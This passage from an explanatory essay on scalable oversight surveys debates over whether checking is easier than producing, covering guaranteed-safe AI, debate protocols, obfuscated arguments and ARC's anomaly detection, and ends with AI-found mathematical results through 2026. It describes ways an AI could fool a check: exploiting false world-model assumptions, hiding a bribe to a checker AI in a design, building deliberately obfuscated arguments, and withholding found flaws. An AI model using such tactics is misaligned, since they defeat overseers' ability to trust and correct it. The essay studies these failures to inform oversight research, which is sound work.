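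The last row is the hopeful case, in which the agent has become better at fooling the check but also much better at the task. The ratio of *b* to *g* is what matters, and greater ability can raise or lower it. A stricter check can also improve the ratio. Starting from the second row, suppose a new test rejects 90% of the good candidates that used to pass and 99% of the bad ones. Only about 1% of the accepted candidates are then bad, though the agent has to produce about eleven times as many candidates for each one accepted. A test that rejects good and bad candidates equally often doesn't improve the ratio.

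### Is checking easier than producing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the cases that matter most have no usable check. He thinks some AI system will have to perform a "pivotal act", something large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people can't perform the act today, the AI's plan must rely on facts they don't know, so they can't work out from their own knowledge what the plan will do. An AI whose plan they could fully understand beforehand would be much weaker than people in that domain. He concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and also safe to use once checked.

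Yudkowsky thinks seeing the whole plan wouldn't be enough. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics that nobody knew then. He also doubts that a second AI can do the checking. The AI that made the design could hide in it the code for a new AI that would share the gains with the checker, and the checker could verify that offer and approve the design.

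Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* and describes his list of disagreements there as mostly stated without argument. He calls Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because he thinks verification is much easier than generation in almost every domain of research and development. He also rejects the idea of a pivotal act. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions that people could check one at a time, such as advancing safety research and demonstrating the risks convincingly.

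Yudkowsky and Christiano have different kinds of checking in mind. Yudkowsky describes an overseer who must foresee all of a plan's real-world effects, whereas a researcher who confirms that an experiment replicates or that a device works doesn't have to foresee everything. Christiano's evidence also comes mostly from work by people who weren't trying to defeat the reviewer.

Wentworth used an example from the theory of computation to argue against the general claim that verifying is easier than generating. People often base this claim on NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so their examples are already selected for easy checking. As a problem outside NP, he gave the task of producing a program that eventually halts. Anyone can write such a program, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

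Christiano replied that people can ask for a clear case. If he asks for a program that halts and receives one whose halting depends on an unsolved mathematical question, he can send it back. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.000001 inches tall, he can ask for a taller one instead of finding a better ruler. In the terms of the selection arithmetic, an overseer who rejects every doubtful case uses a stricter check.

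Wentworth did not think this would work against an adversary, who looks for cases that seem clear to the overseer but that the overseer will judge wrongly. He thought reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's is secure. Christiano agreed that verifying arbitrary software is harder, but said this is because a defender has to guard every part of a program, while an attacker needs only one hole. He proposed applying the asymmetry again by having a second AI look for holes and show them to the overseer. Finding a hole is hard, but confirming a real one that someone has pointed out is usually quite easy.

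It remains an empirical question whether there are flaws that people can't recognize even when someone points them out. Wentworth said that a lack of known examples proves little, since people would mostly fail to notice them. He took the unreliability of jury trials as indirect evidence that one lawyer can expose a fault in another's argument without the jury being able to tell. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and for fields where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if Alice claims that software has a security hole and he can't follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in. Before withdrawing from the exchange, Christiano said he had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognize the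 trick once someone explained it.

The break-in is close to a complete specification for the claim that a hole exists. But an overseer who puts the software into use is approving the opposite claim, that no hole exists, and nobody has such a demonstration for that. Christiano's remedy therefore works only as well as the search for holes. If the searcher misses the same flaws as the overseer, or chooses not to report them, the software looks secure.

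In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this question, and gives Christiano's view "approximately-zero probability". He expects that most of the things he has bought, from his keyboard to his refrigerator, are bad in ways he hasn't noticed and would have paid to avoid, because manufacturers gain little from fixing faults buyers can't see. He expects safety research done by AI to have unnoticed faults too, and HCH, the tree of people who delegate to each other, to repeat the problem at every level.

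One reply to Wentworth was that this is a different claim. A refrigerator can have flaws that its owner will never find, and noticing them would still be easier than building a better refrigerator. That comparison is right, but it doesn't settle whether an overseer is safe. Checking can take a thousandth of the effort of producing and still let through enough bad results to spoil the selection. An overseer needs *b* to be small compared with *g*, regardless of the effort involved.

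Checking is less clearly easier than inventing when the effort of learning to check is included. In a related discussion, one participant argued that recognizing good ciphers, attacks and formal definitions is easier than inventing them, even though people often make mistakes. Another guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, may have taken about a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning what a good cipher has to withstand, such as the main types of attack. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, either. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that human evaluation has a decent record in biology, physics and computer science, where experiments correct people's judgement, and a worse one in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future.

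Christiano concedes to Yudkowsky that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI optimize as hard as possible. He is most optimistic about rewards that become smarter along with the agent, which the amplified overseer is meant to provide. She can't make *b* zero, but she may keep it from growing as the agent improves.

### Writing specifications for the open world

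Another approach is to extend formal proof to the world outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a framework with three parts:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
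- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the company network, the world model would have to describe the traffic, the staff and the intruders. The specification might require the chance of someone copying the customer database in any quarter to stay below 1 in 10,000. The verifier would then have to prove that the new rules meet that specification. The overseer would need to understand the model and the specification, but not the rules or their author.

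A proof that an action is safe is only as reliable as the world model it assumes. Even inside a computer, a proof that a program protects a secret usually assumes that memory keeps what the program writes there. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could flip bits in some memory chips by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, an attack called Rowhammer. A proof based on the usual model of memory would still have been valid, but the secret would have been at risk. A model of an office needs many more assumptions, and an agent that searches for plans that pass the check will tend to find ones that pass because an assumption is false.

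In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds accepts verification as an important part of a portfolio of safety measures but warns against expecting too much of it. One reason is that he doesn't think explicitly written software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Developers should use explicit software wherever it performs better, but the remaining tasks will still carry risks that need other safety measures.

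Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the general approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. Progress has been easier where the specification already exists. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* predicts that AI will become much better at tasks whose results people can verify, making its abilities very uneven, and that there will be "a world where anything we can measure will be solved". If that forecast is right, AI's abilities will grow fastest where overseers need the least help.

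### STEM AI

One of Hubinger's proposals changes the agent's training instead of the specification. *STEM AI* would learn only from problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and its developers would use transparency tools to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. The aim is to build a very capable problem-solver that has no detailed model of people and so is much less able to deceive them.

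An agent that knows nothing about its overseer can't search for the arguments or appearances that would win her over, which removes one of the main ways *b* can rise in the selection arithmetic. But it may still happen on designs that pass her tests only because she forgot to list a property. In pure mathematics she could rely on a proof checker and would only have to read the statement. In engineering, the air conditioner problem remains, and a system that knows little about people may be less likely to warn her that a design is uncomfortable or dangerous to live with.

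STEM AI also gives up much of what people want from AI. On Hubinger's criterion of performance competitiveness, it would do well at designing a chip or proving a theorem but badly at negotiating a contract or running a company. The strongest general systems learn from large amounts of human writing, and developers would have to give up much of that data to keep their system ignorant of people. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that someone can turn any system meant only to answer questions into one that takes actions, by asking it which action would be best, requesting the answer as a series of commands for a robot, and running it in a loop.

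## Theory of debate and machine-checked explanations as substitutes for understanding

Most open-world actions will never have a complete specification, and an overseer often can't follow the strategy behind them. Researchers have proposed two ways to give her better grounds for approval than a good result. In a debate, a second AI looks for faults in the first AI's proposal, and the overseer judges the dispute. In the approach ARC proposed after its competition on eliciting latent knowledge, a program uses an explanation that no person reads to check whether a good result came about in the usual way.

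### Judging a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them compete in a zero-sum debate before a human judge. Both agents see a question or a proposed action, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have forgotten about the passport, but she can assess each point once someone raises it. She hears only one line of argument, not everything that could be said for either place, and each agent had reason to make its side as strong as possible. In the same way,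 the head of security could judge a dispute about the four hundred filter rules by looking at the one sensor that the second agent says they bypass.

Debate works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting. In their first small experiment, two agents competed to convince a program that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

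### What a weak judge can decide

The theory replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can decide the problems in the class P. If one agent supplies an answer for it to check, it can decide the problems in NP. Adding a second agent who can object to the answer lets the judge decide more problems, and each extra turn can add more still. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's length and both agents play optimally, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

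For example, Alice and Bob might debate how many primes there are below 2<sup>100</sup>, a 31-digit number. Alice gives the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge, who until then has only added and subtracted, tests whether that number is prime. She could never have counted the primes herself, and she doesn't learn why the total is what it is. But Alice can be sure of winning only if her original total is right.

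The theorem assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power, so that Bob can always tell which half contains the lie, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only", since no real learning system could solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, which are dishonest arguments with a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can locate.

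Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime, although someone made it by multiplying two secret primes. She divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. A fast test shows Alice and her opponent, Bob, that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal a factor. To attack the right range, Bob would have to know roughly where the smaller prime lies, and nobody knows an efficient way to find that out. If he guesses, he has one chance in ten of being right. Each correct guess narrows the range tenfold, so he needs about 300 in a row to reach a single number, and after one wrong guess he is attacking a true claim.

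Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried about arguments in ordinary language, which debaters in their experiments had produced about physics questions. In their recipe, a debater defends a false answer with a claim that sounds relevant and would have about an even chance of being true even if the answer were wrong, then repeats the step. After ten such claims, about five are false on average, and the debater needn't know which.

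A judge may be unable to tell an honest argument from one with a hidden flaw. If Alice gives a long, correct argument in which every step matters, a dishonest Bob can claim that it contains a flaw he can't locate. Almost every step the judge checks is sound whether or not the argument is flawed. If she sides with Bob in such cases, she rejects good arguments, and if she sides with Alice, she accepts bad ones. An overseer faces the same dilemma when an action works for hidden reasons.

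Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited power, a judge can trust only what they could have proved by writing out the whole argument for her to check. They thought this might also be an important limit on iterated amplification. Writing out the whole argument may be impractical because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version of a computation that people can judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the version that another AI could judge is short.

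### Asking for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed debate so that one debater, Bob, no longer has to find the flaw in the argument of the other, Alice. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. A person judges the last claim.

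Alice's score depends on how far off Bob was in the direction she named. In the example of the 617-digit number, Bob can say that Alice's main claim is certainly false, that exactly one of her ten smaller claims is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. These figures are consistent. Alice doesn't know which range contains the factor either. If she picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, so on average she gains nothing, even though Bob doesn't know which claim is false.

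Before the last round, Bob is scored against his own estimates for the smaller claims instead of the truth, so he loses points if they contradict his earlier figure. Because the stakes rise each round, if Bob lies early and tells the truth later, an honest Alice then wins more than she has lost so far.

The protocol rewards honesty under two conditions:

- **Provability.** Alice must be able to answer correctly every smaller question in her own argument.
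- **Stability.** Small doubts about the smaller claims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs ten claims to be true, a 1% doubt about each can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ = 10. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ<sup>d</sup>, where *d* is the number of times Alice splits a claim. For *d* = 5, training needs about 1,000 debates at ρ = 4 and 100,000 at ρ = 10. At ρ = 10, Bob would do at least as well by attacking one of ten claims at random in each round.

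Alice loses when she makes a true but unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol doesn't distinguish unstable true arguments from unstable false ones. Safety holds even without stability, since for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can limit her average score.

But the proof only shows that such a Bob exists. It constructs his strategy by a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. The bound on his effort also contains the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of claims in each split. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. Because this is an upper bound, a trained estimator might need far less effort. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a judge can't rely on the result of any single debate.

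The main theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error caused by the definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the corrected definition.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) is a plain account of the original version of the protocol. In a comment on it, Barnes admired the technical work but said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples that first showed the problem of obfuscated arguments. She said an overseer could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is accepting the honest ones. She gave two reasons for hope, that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice and that a protocol may be able to tell whether the debaters would know where to look if there were a flaw.

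In the same discussion, Irving also said that Alice and Bob must have similar abilities and knowledge, for example because they are copies of one model. In the example of the 617-digit number, an Alice who knew which range hid the factor could collect 0.9 by saying that Bob's 90% was too high there. Irving said that any result of this kind needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". This is informed oversight again, with Bob as the one who must be informed. A commenter asked what happens if people misjudge a whole class of claims, such as any that sound negative. Irving agreed that such a bias could make the method unsafe, because the theorem assumes that human judgement is correct.

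### Explanations written for a program

The overseer could also rely on an explanation that she can't read. Unlike proofs, ARC's *heuristic arguments* may assume that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, so a better argument can overturn them.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an AI that causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the structure of the AI shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating the chance of each condition separately takes about three million trials in total, whereas running the AI until a catastrophe occurred would take about 10<sup>18</sup>.

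For a real neural network, ARC expects the explanation to be in a formal language, perhaps as long as the network and just as hard for people to understand. An algorithm called the *estimator* would read it. The estimator must not assume that cases it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has. Suppose a crude argument suggests that a network's output averages 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. ARC's estimator would count those hundred inputs but still estimate an average of 0 for the remaining inputs until it received an explanation that covered them. This requirement addresses the earlier worry about a process that is right only where someone checks.

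An estimator gives less assurance than a proof checker. In the version ARC considers useful in practice, a second algorithm monitors the network's training and produces the explanation along the way, and the estimator uses that explanation without verifying it. Verification would multiply the running time by roughly the size of the network, which ARC expects to be impractical.

### The same reason as before

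*Mechanistic anomaly detection* applies such explanations to the question that ARC asked about the diamond in the vault, whether a result looks good for the normal reason. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about the approach, describes it roughly like this:

1. Collect cases in which the model did well and people trust the result.
2. Search for a heuristic argument that explains why it did well there. The argument will refer to *features*, which are simple functions of the network's internal values, such as the product of three of them.
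3. When the model does well on a new input, predict its score from those features alone.
4. If the features account for the score, treat the case as normal. If they don't, the model did well for some other reason, so flag it.

Suppose the network agent's model predicts how many alarms a set of rules will leave each month. A few features account for its predictions on rules that people have checked. For the four hundred new rules, those features predict 40 alarms, but the full model predicts 3. Something that played no part in the trusted cases accounts for the difference of 37 alarms, and it might be traffic that avoids the sensors. The head of security can reject the change even if no one can identify the cause.

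The method needs care with new strategies, which may work for reasons that no trusted case shares. The new rules may stop intruders in a way nobody has seen before, and the overseer wants to allow that. She needs the alarm count to reflect attacks in the normal way, whatever is keeping the attackers out. If the explanation covers more than that, the detector will flag every original idea. The detector also can't warn her about a fact that doesn't affect the result, such as the agent's knowledge that the rules will fail at the end of the quarter.

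*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested a simpler form of the idea on models trained to behave normally in some situations and abnormally in others. The detectors learned from trusted examples and flagged cases that differed substantially from them. They did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston et al. thought such methods might be good enough when little is at stake. Because these detectors look for differences and don't explain why the model does well, their failures are weak evidence about whether heuristic arguments would work.

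### Where ARC's programme stands

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on estimation. Its *matching sampling principle* holds that any type of network has an estimator that, given a suitable explanation, is at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time. ARC said in 2025 that it had such a method for networks with random weights, though it was still checking the proof. It had made partial progress on two-layer networks with only the second layer trained. By late September 2026, it had also launched a public contest to improve its methods for random networks.

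A random network has learned nothing that needs explaining, so these results leave the main problem open. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC, speaking only for himself, writes that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and turning it into useful advice. He says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a finished network's workings could be hidden that way, no one could explain them afterwards, which is why ARC wants to watch the training.

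The same post describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher can't say how it would work, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

### Which standard each one meets

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate between AIs, expresses the hope that the judge will end up fully understanding why the answer is correct. This can happen when the decisive points are few, as with the holiday, and then her endorsement is understanding-based. In the debate about primes, she understands only one number, and she believes the total because a capable opponent had every incentive to expose a lie and couldn't. When the debate is about an action, this kind of endorsement is foresight-based, because she expects a good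 outcome before seeing any results. But she depends on the opposing agent for that foresight, and she loses it if that agent knows less than the one proposing the action.

Mechanistic anomaly detection belongs with outcome-based endorsement. The overseer still approves the rules because the alarm figures are good, and she may not know why the rules work or what to expect from them next quarter. The detector would show only that the figures came about in the usual way. That would be enough to catch the disabled alarm, but no one yet has a detector that does this reliably. ARC's estimates of how often a system would cause a catastrophe are nearer to foresight, since they would cover situations that nobody has tested. But an algorithm would produce these estimates, and the overseer would have to trust them without being able to follow how it reached them.

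## The record of verified discoveries

Since 2022, AI systems have found algorithms, mathematical objects and proofs that nobody could explain at first. People have accepted many of them because they passed a check. These are the most favourable cases for outcome-based endorsement, but how strongly each one supports it depends on what the system searched, what its users specified and how they checked the result.

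### Matrix multiplication

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. It played a game on a three-dimensional table of numbers, in which each entry corresponds to an equation that a correct method must satisfy. Each move picks one product and subtracts its contribution from the table, and the player tries to bring every entry to zero in as few moves as possible. When every entry is zero, the method satisfies every equation, which proves that it is correct.

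The benchmark for multiplying 4×4 matrices was Strassen's method applied twice, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The equations for a valid method then require only that certain sums be odd or even, so this one works for matrices of bits but not for ordinary numbers. By combining methods for small matrices, AlphaTensor also improved the best known counts for more than 70 larger sizes.

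AlphaTensor found fast ways to multiply a vector by small skew-symmetric matrices, whose entries change sign when rows and columns are swapped. These examples led to a general method, with a proof, for every size *n*. It needs about *n*²/2 multiplications, whereas the previous method needed *n*². The proof explains the general method, but nobody needed it to use the methods for small matrices.

AlphaTensor's developers also rewarded it for finding algorithms that ran fast on an Nvidia V100 and a Google TPU v2, so they measured speed as well as running the exact check of correctness.

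The mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer soon improved on AlphaTensor's method for 5×5 matrices modulo 2, from 96 multiplications to 95. Write a⊗b⊗c for "multiply the sum *a* of entries of the first matrix by the sum *b* of entries of the second, and add the result to the answers listed in *c*". If two products share the part *a*, they can be exchanged for two others with the same total:

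a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b′⊗c′ = a⊗(b + b′)⊗c + a⊗b′⊗(c′ − c)

Kauers and Moosbauer call this a *flip*. A computer makes random flips until two products share two of their three parts. It then merges them into one, which saves a multiplication. Every flip turns a correct method into another correct method, so the search's result is known to be correct.

Kauers and Moosbauer reached 95 by starting from AlphaTensor's method. The same search got no lower than 97 from the ordinary method, according to *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (2023). So they could build on AlphaTensor's discovery without knowing why it worked. The 2023 paper changed the search by allowing extra "plus" steps, and reached 94 from the ordinary method on a single processor thread. Moosbauer and Poole later lowered the record again by searching only symmetric methods, according to *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast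 Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (2026). This restriction excludes some methods but makes the search much smaller.

### Sorting routines

AlphaDev, which DeepMind published in 2023, searched for short sequences of processor instructions that sort a handful of numbers. Programs that sort long lists break them into tiny ones, so they run such routines very often.

A sorting routine that only compares and moves numbers behaves the same way for any numbers in the same order. Counting ties, three numbers can come in 13 orders and five numbers in 541. If the routine correctly sorts one example of each order, it therefore sorts every input correctly.

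AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the version it replaced. People could explain this saving afterwards. The older routine computes the smallest of *A*, *B* and *C* at a point where earlier instructions have already ensured that *B* ≤ *C*, so the smaller of *A* and *B* is the answer and the comparison with *C* is unnecessary.

DeepMind also claimed that its routines were faster than the best human ones, which nobody can check by listing the possible input orders. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, timed AlphaDev's routine against a straightforward one of his own that compiles to 18 instructions. After he subtracted the time both spent reading the data, AlphaDev's took about 6% longer. He thought someone had very likely written his routine before. His timings come from his own setup, and he encouraged readers to repeat them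 on their own machines.

*Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) tested AlphaDev's routines inside complete sorting programs. In merge sort, the routines for six, seven and eight numbers sped up sorting substantially on lists of 10,000 to a million items, and the gains were larger when the list was already in order. Most of the routines for lists of varying length gave no significant improvement. People could accept AlphaDev's routines as correct without reservation, but whether they were faster depended on the program, the data and the machine.

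### Searching for programs

DeepMind's FunSearch, also published in 2023, searches for programs that build mathematical objects. A language model writes a program, a computer runs it and scores the output, and the model uses the best programs to write the next one.

One of FunSearch's targets was the *cap set* problem, which asks for the largest possible set of points with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, with coordinates 0, 1 and 2, there are 6,561 points to choose from. FunSearch found a set of 512, beating the previous best of 496. A checker takes each of the 130,816 pairs of points, works out the one point that would complete their line, and confirms that it isn't in the set.

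The program ranks the points by a short rule, so someone can read it as well as check the set. When DeepMind's researchers and their collaborators read code that FunSearch had written for a related problem, they noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They built that symmetry into a new search and improved a bound on how fast cap sets grow. The original result was acceptable without this insight.

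AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the same idea to larger programs. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), it keeps a population of candidate programs, has language models propose changes, and builds new candidates from those that score best. The language models are not trained on the problem. The 2026 paper used OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation that lets outsiders use the approach, to search for matrices with many ones that avoid certain forbidden patterns.

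AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and it is not limited to arithmetic modulo 2. But the method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so it saved nothing in practice for ordinary matrices.

*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. Because (*AP*)(*P*⁻¹*B*) = *AB* for any invertible matrix *P*, a change of coordinates turns one correct method into another with the same number of multiplications. The paper gives details for a related AlphaEvolve method, which multiplies a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix with 63 multiplications. A change of coordinates using three diagonal matrices, whose diagonal entries are all 1 or the imaginary unit, turns it into a method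 that uses only rational numbers. The researchers found this change by using the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's method to guide an algebraic search. They needed to know some of the method's structure, but not how AlphaEvolve had found it.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on many problems, including a puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The puzzle asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an *n*×*n* board while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and column. The prompt asked for a construction that works for every *n*, but the score counted only values of *n* that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for every perfect square. The check was exact, so the tilings were right for every size it covered. Sometimes the program generated the right answer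 directly, and at other times it found a tiling that worked without identifying the underlying principle. When Georgiev and colleagues ran one such program on all *n*, its tilings were also optimal for some other sizes, but not all.

### Proofs in 2026

A construction can be checked by calculation, but most mathematical claims need a proof. In February 2026, OpenAI shared its model's attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August, the company was pairing its model's proofs with versions that the proof checker Lean could verify.

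OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described results on problems such as how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computation at an existing model's prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model, which also wrote the Lean proofs, and OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness.

Lean can't check whether a proof is original. Experts who read the papers told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it, although OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade.

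In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a prize of $1 million each. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it.

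OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof, which turned out to differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, first show how this can happen with a small example, the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave an AI model a false proof based on the factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which fails at *x* = 0, where it gives −1 instead of 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean accepted this proof even though the argument the researchers had supplied was wrong.

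In the Navier–Stokes proof, one written lemma bounds *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, so it proves something weaker. The written argument sums terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)³ over a two-dimensional grid of points *k*, while the Lean argument uses a fourth power. Both sums are finite, since any power above 2 is enough in two dimensions. Lean hasn't checked the lemma as written, though the mismatch doesn't show that the lemma is false. The bound and the argument also differ in a second example, about pressure.

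Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem but make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program will halt. This is a worst-case result, and people can still compare one paper with its formal version. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

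### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. It therefore published results for about one problem in eleven. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

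OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also corrected proofs, hypotheses and statements of results in 14 more manuscripts, after what Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* describes as an internal audit.

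Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expected some of the proofs without Lean verification to contain errors, possibly serious ones. These proofs are slow to read. One mathematician called some of the texts "AI garbage", and another reported that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

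Later that month OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. The written proof ran to 1,147 pages. A committee of five physicists checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, stated the right problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied it did. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

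In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit disputes the claim that the proof solves half of the Millennium problem. He is harsher about a companion result, which OpenAI described as completing the Standard Model of particle physics, because it has no Higgs field. He objects to how OpenAI's descriptions match the formal statements, and a proof checker can't settle that.

### The Riemann hypothesis

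On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper. He said in the note that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

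The next day, the organizations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified that both the formal statement and the proof were correct, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, describes his own check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He compiled all 175,187 files, listed the assumptions the theorems rest on, and found only Lean's three standard axioms. He then replayed every file through Lean's kernel and checked the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on with a second, independently written kernel. Neither kernel found an error. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model found the proof, but he published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks.

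People have made quick progress on simplifying the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000, both written with Claude's help. *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the compact version also passed independent checks. The team could safely cut 99.6% of the code because they could rerun the checker on what remained.

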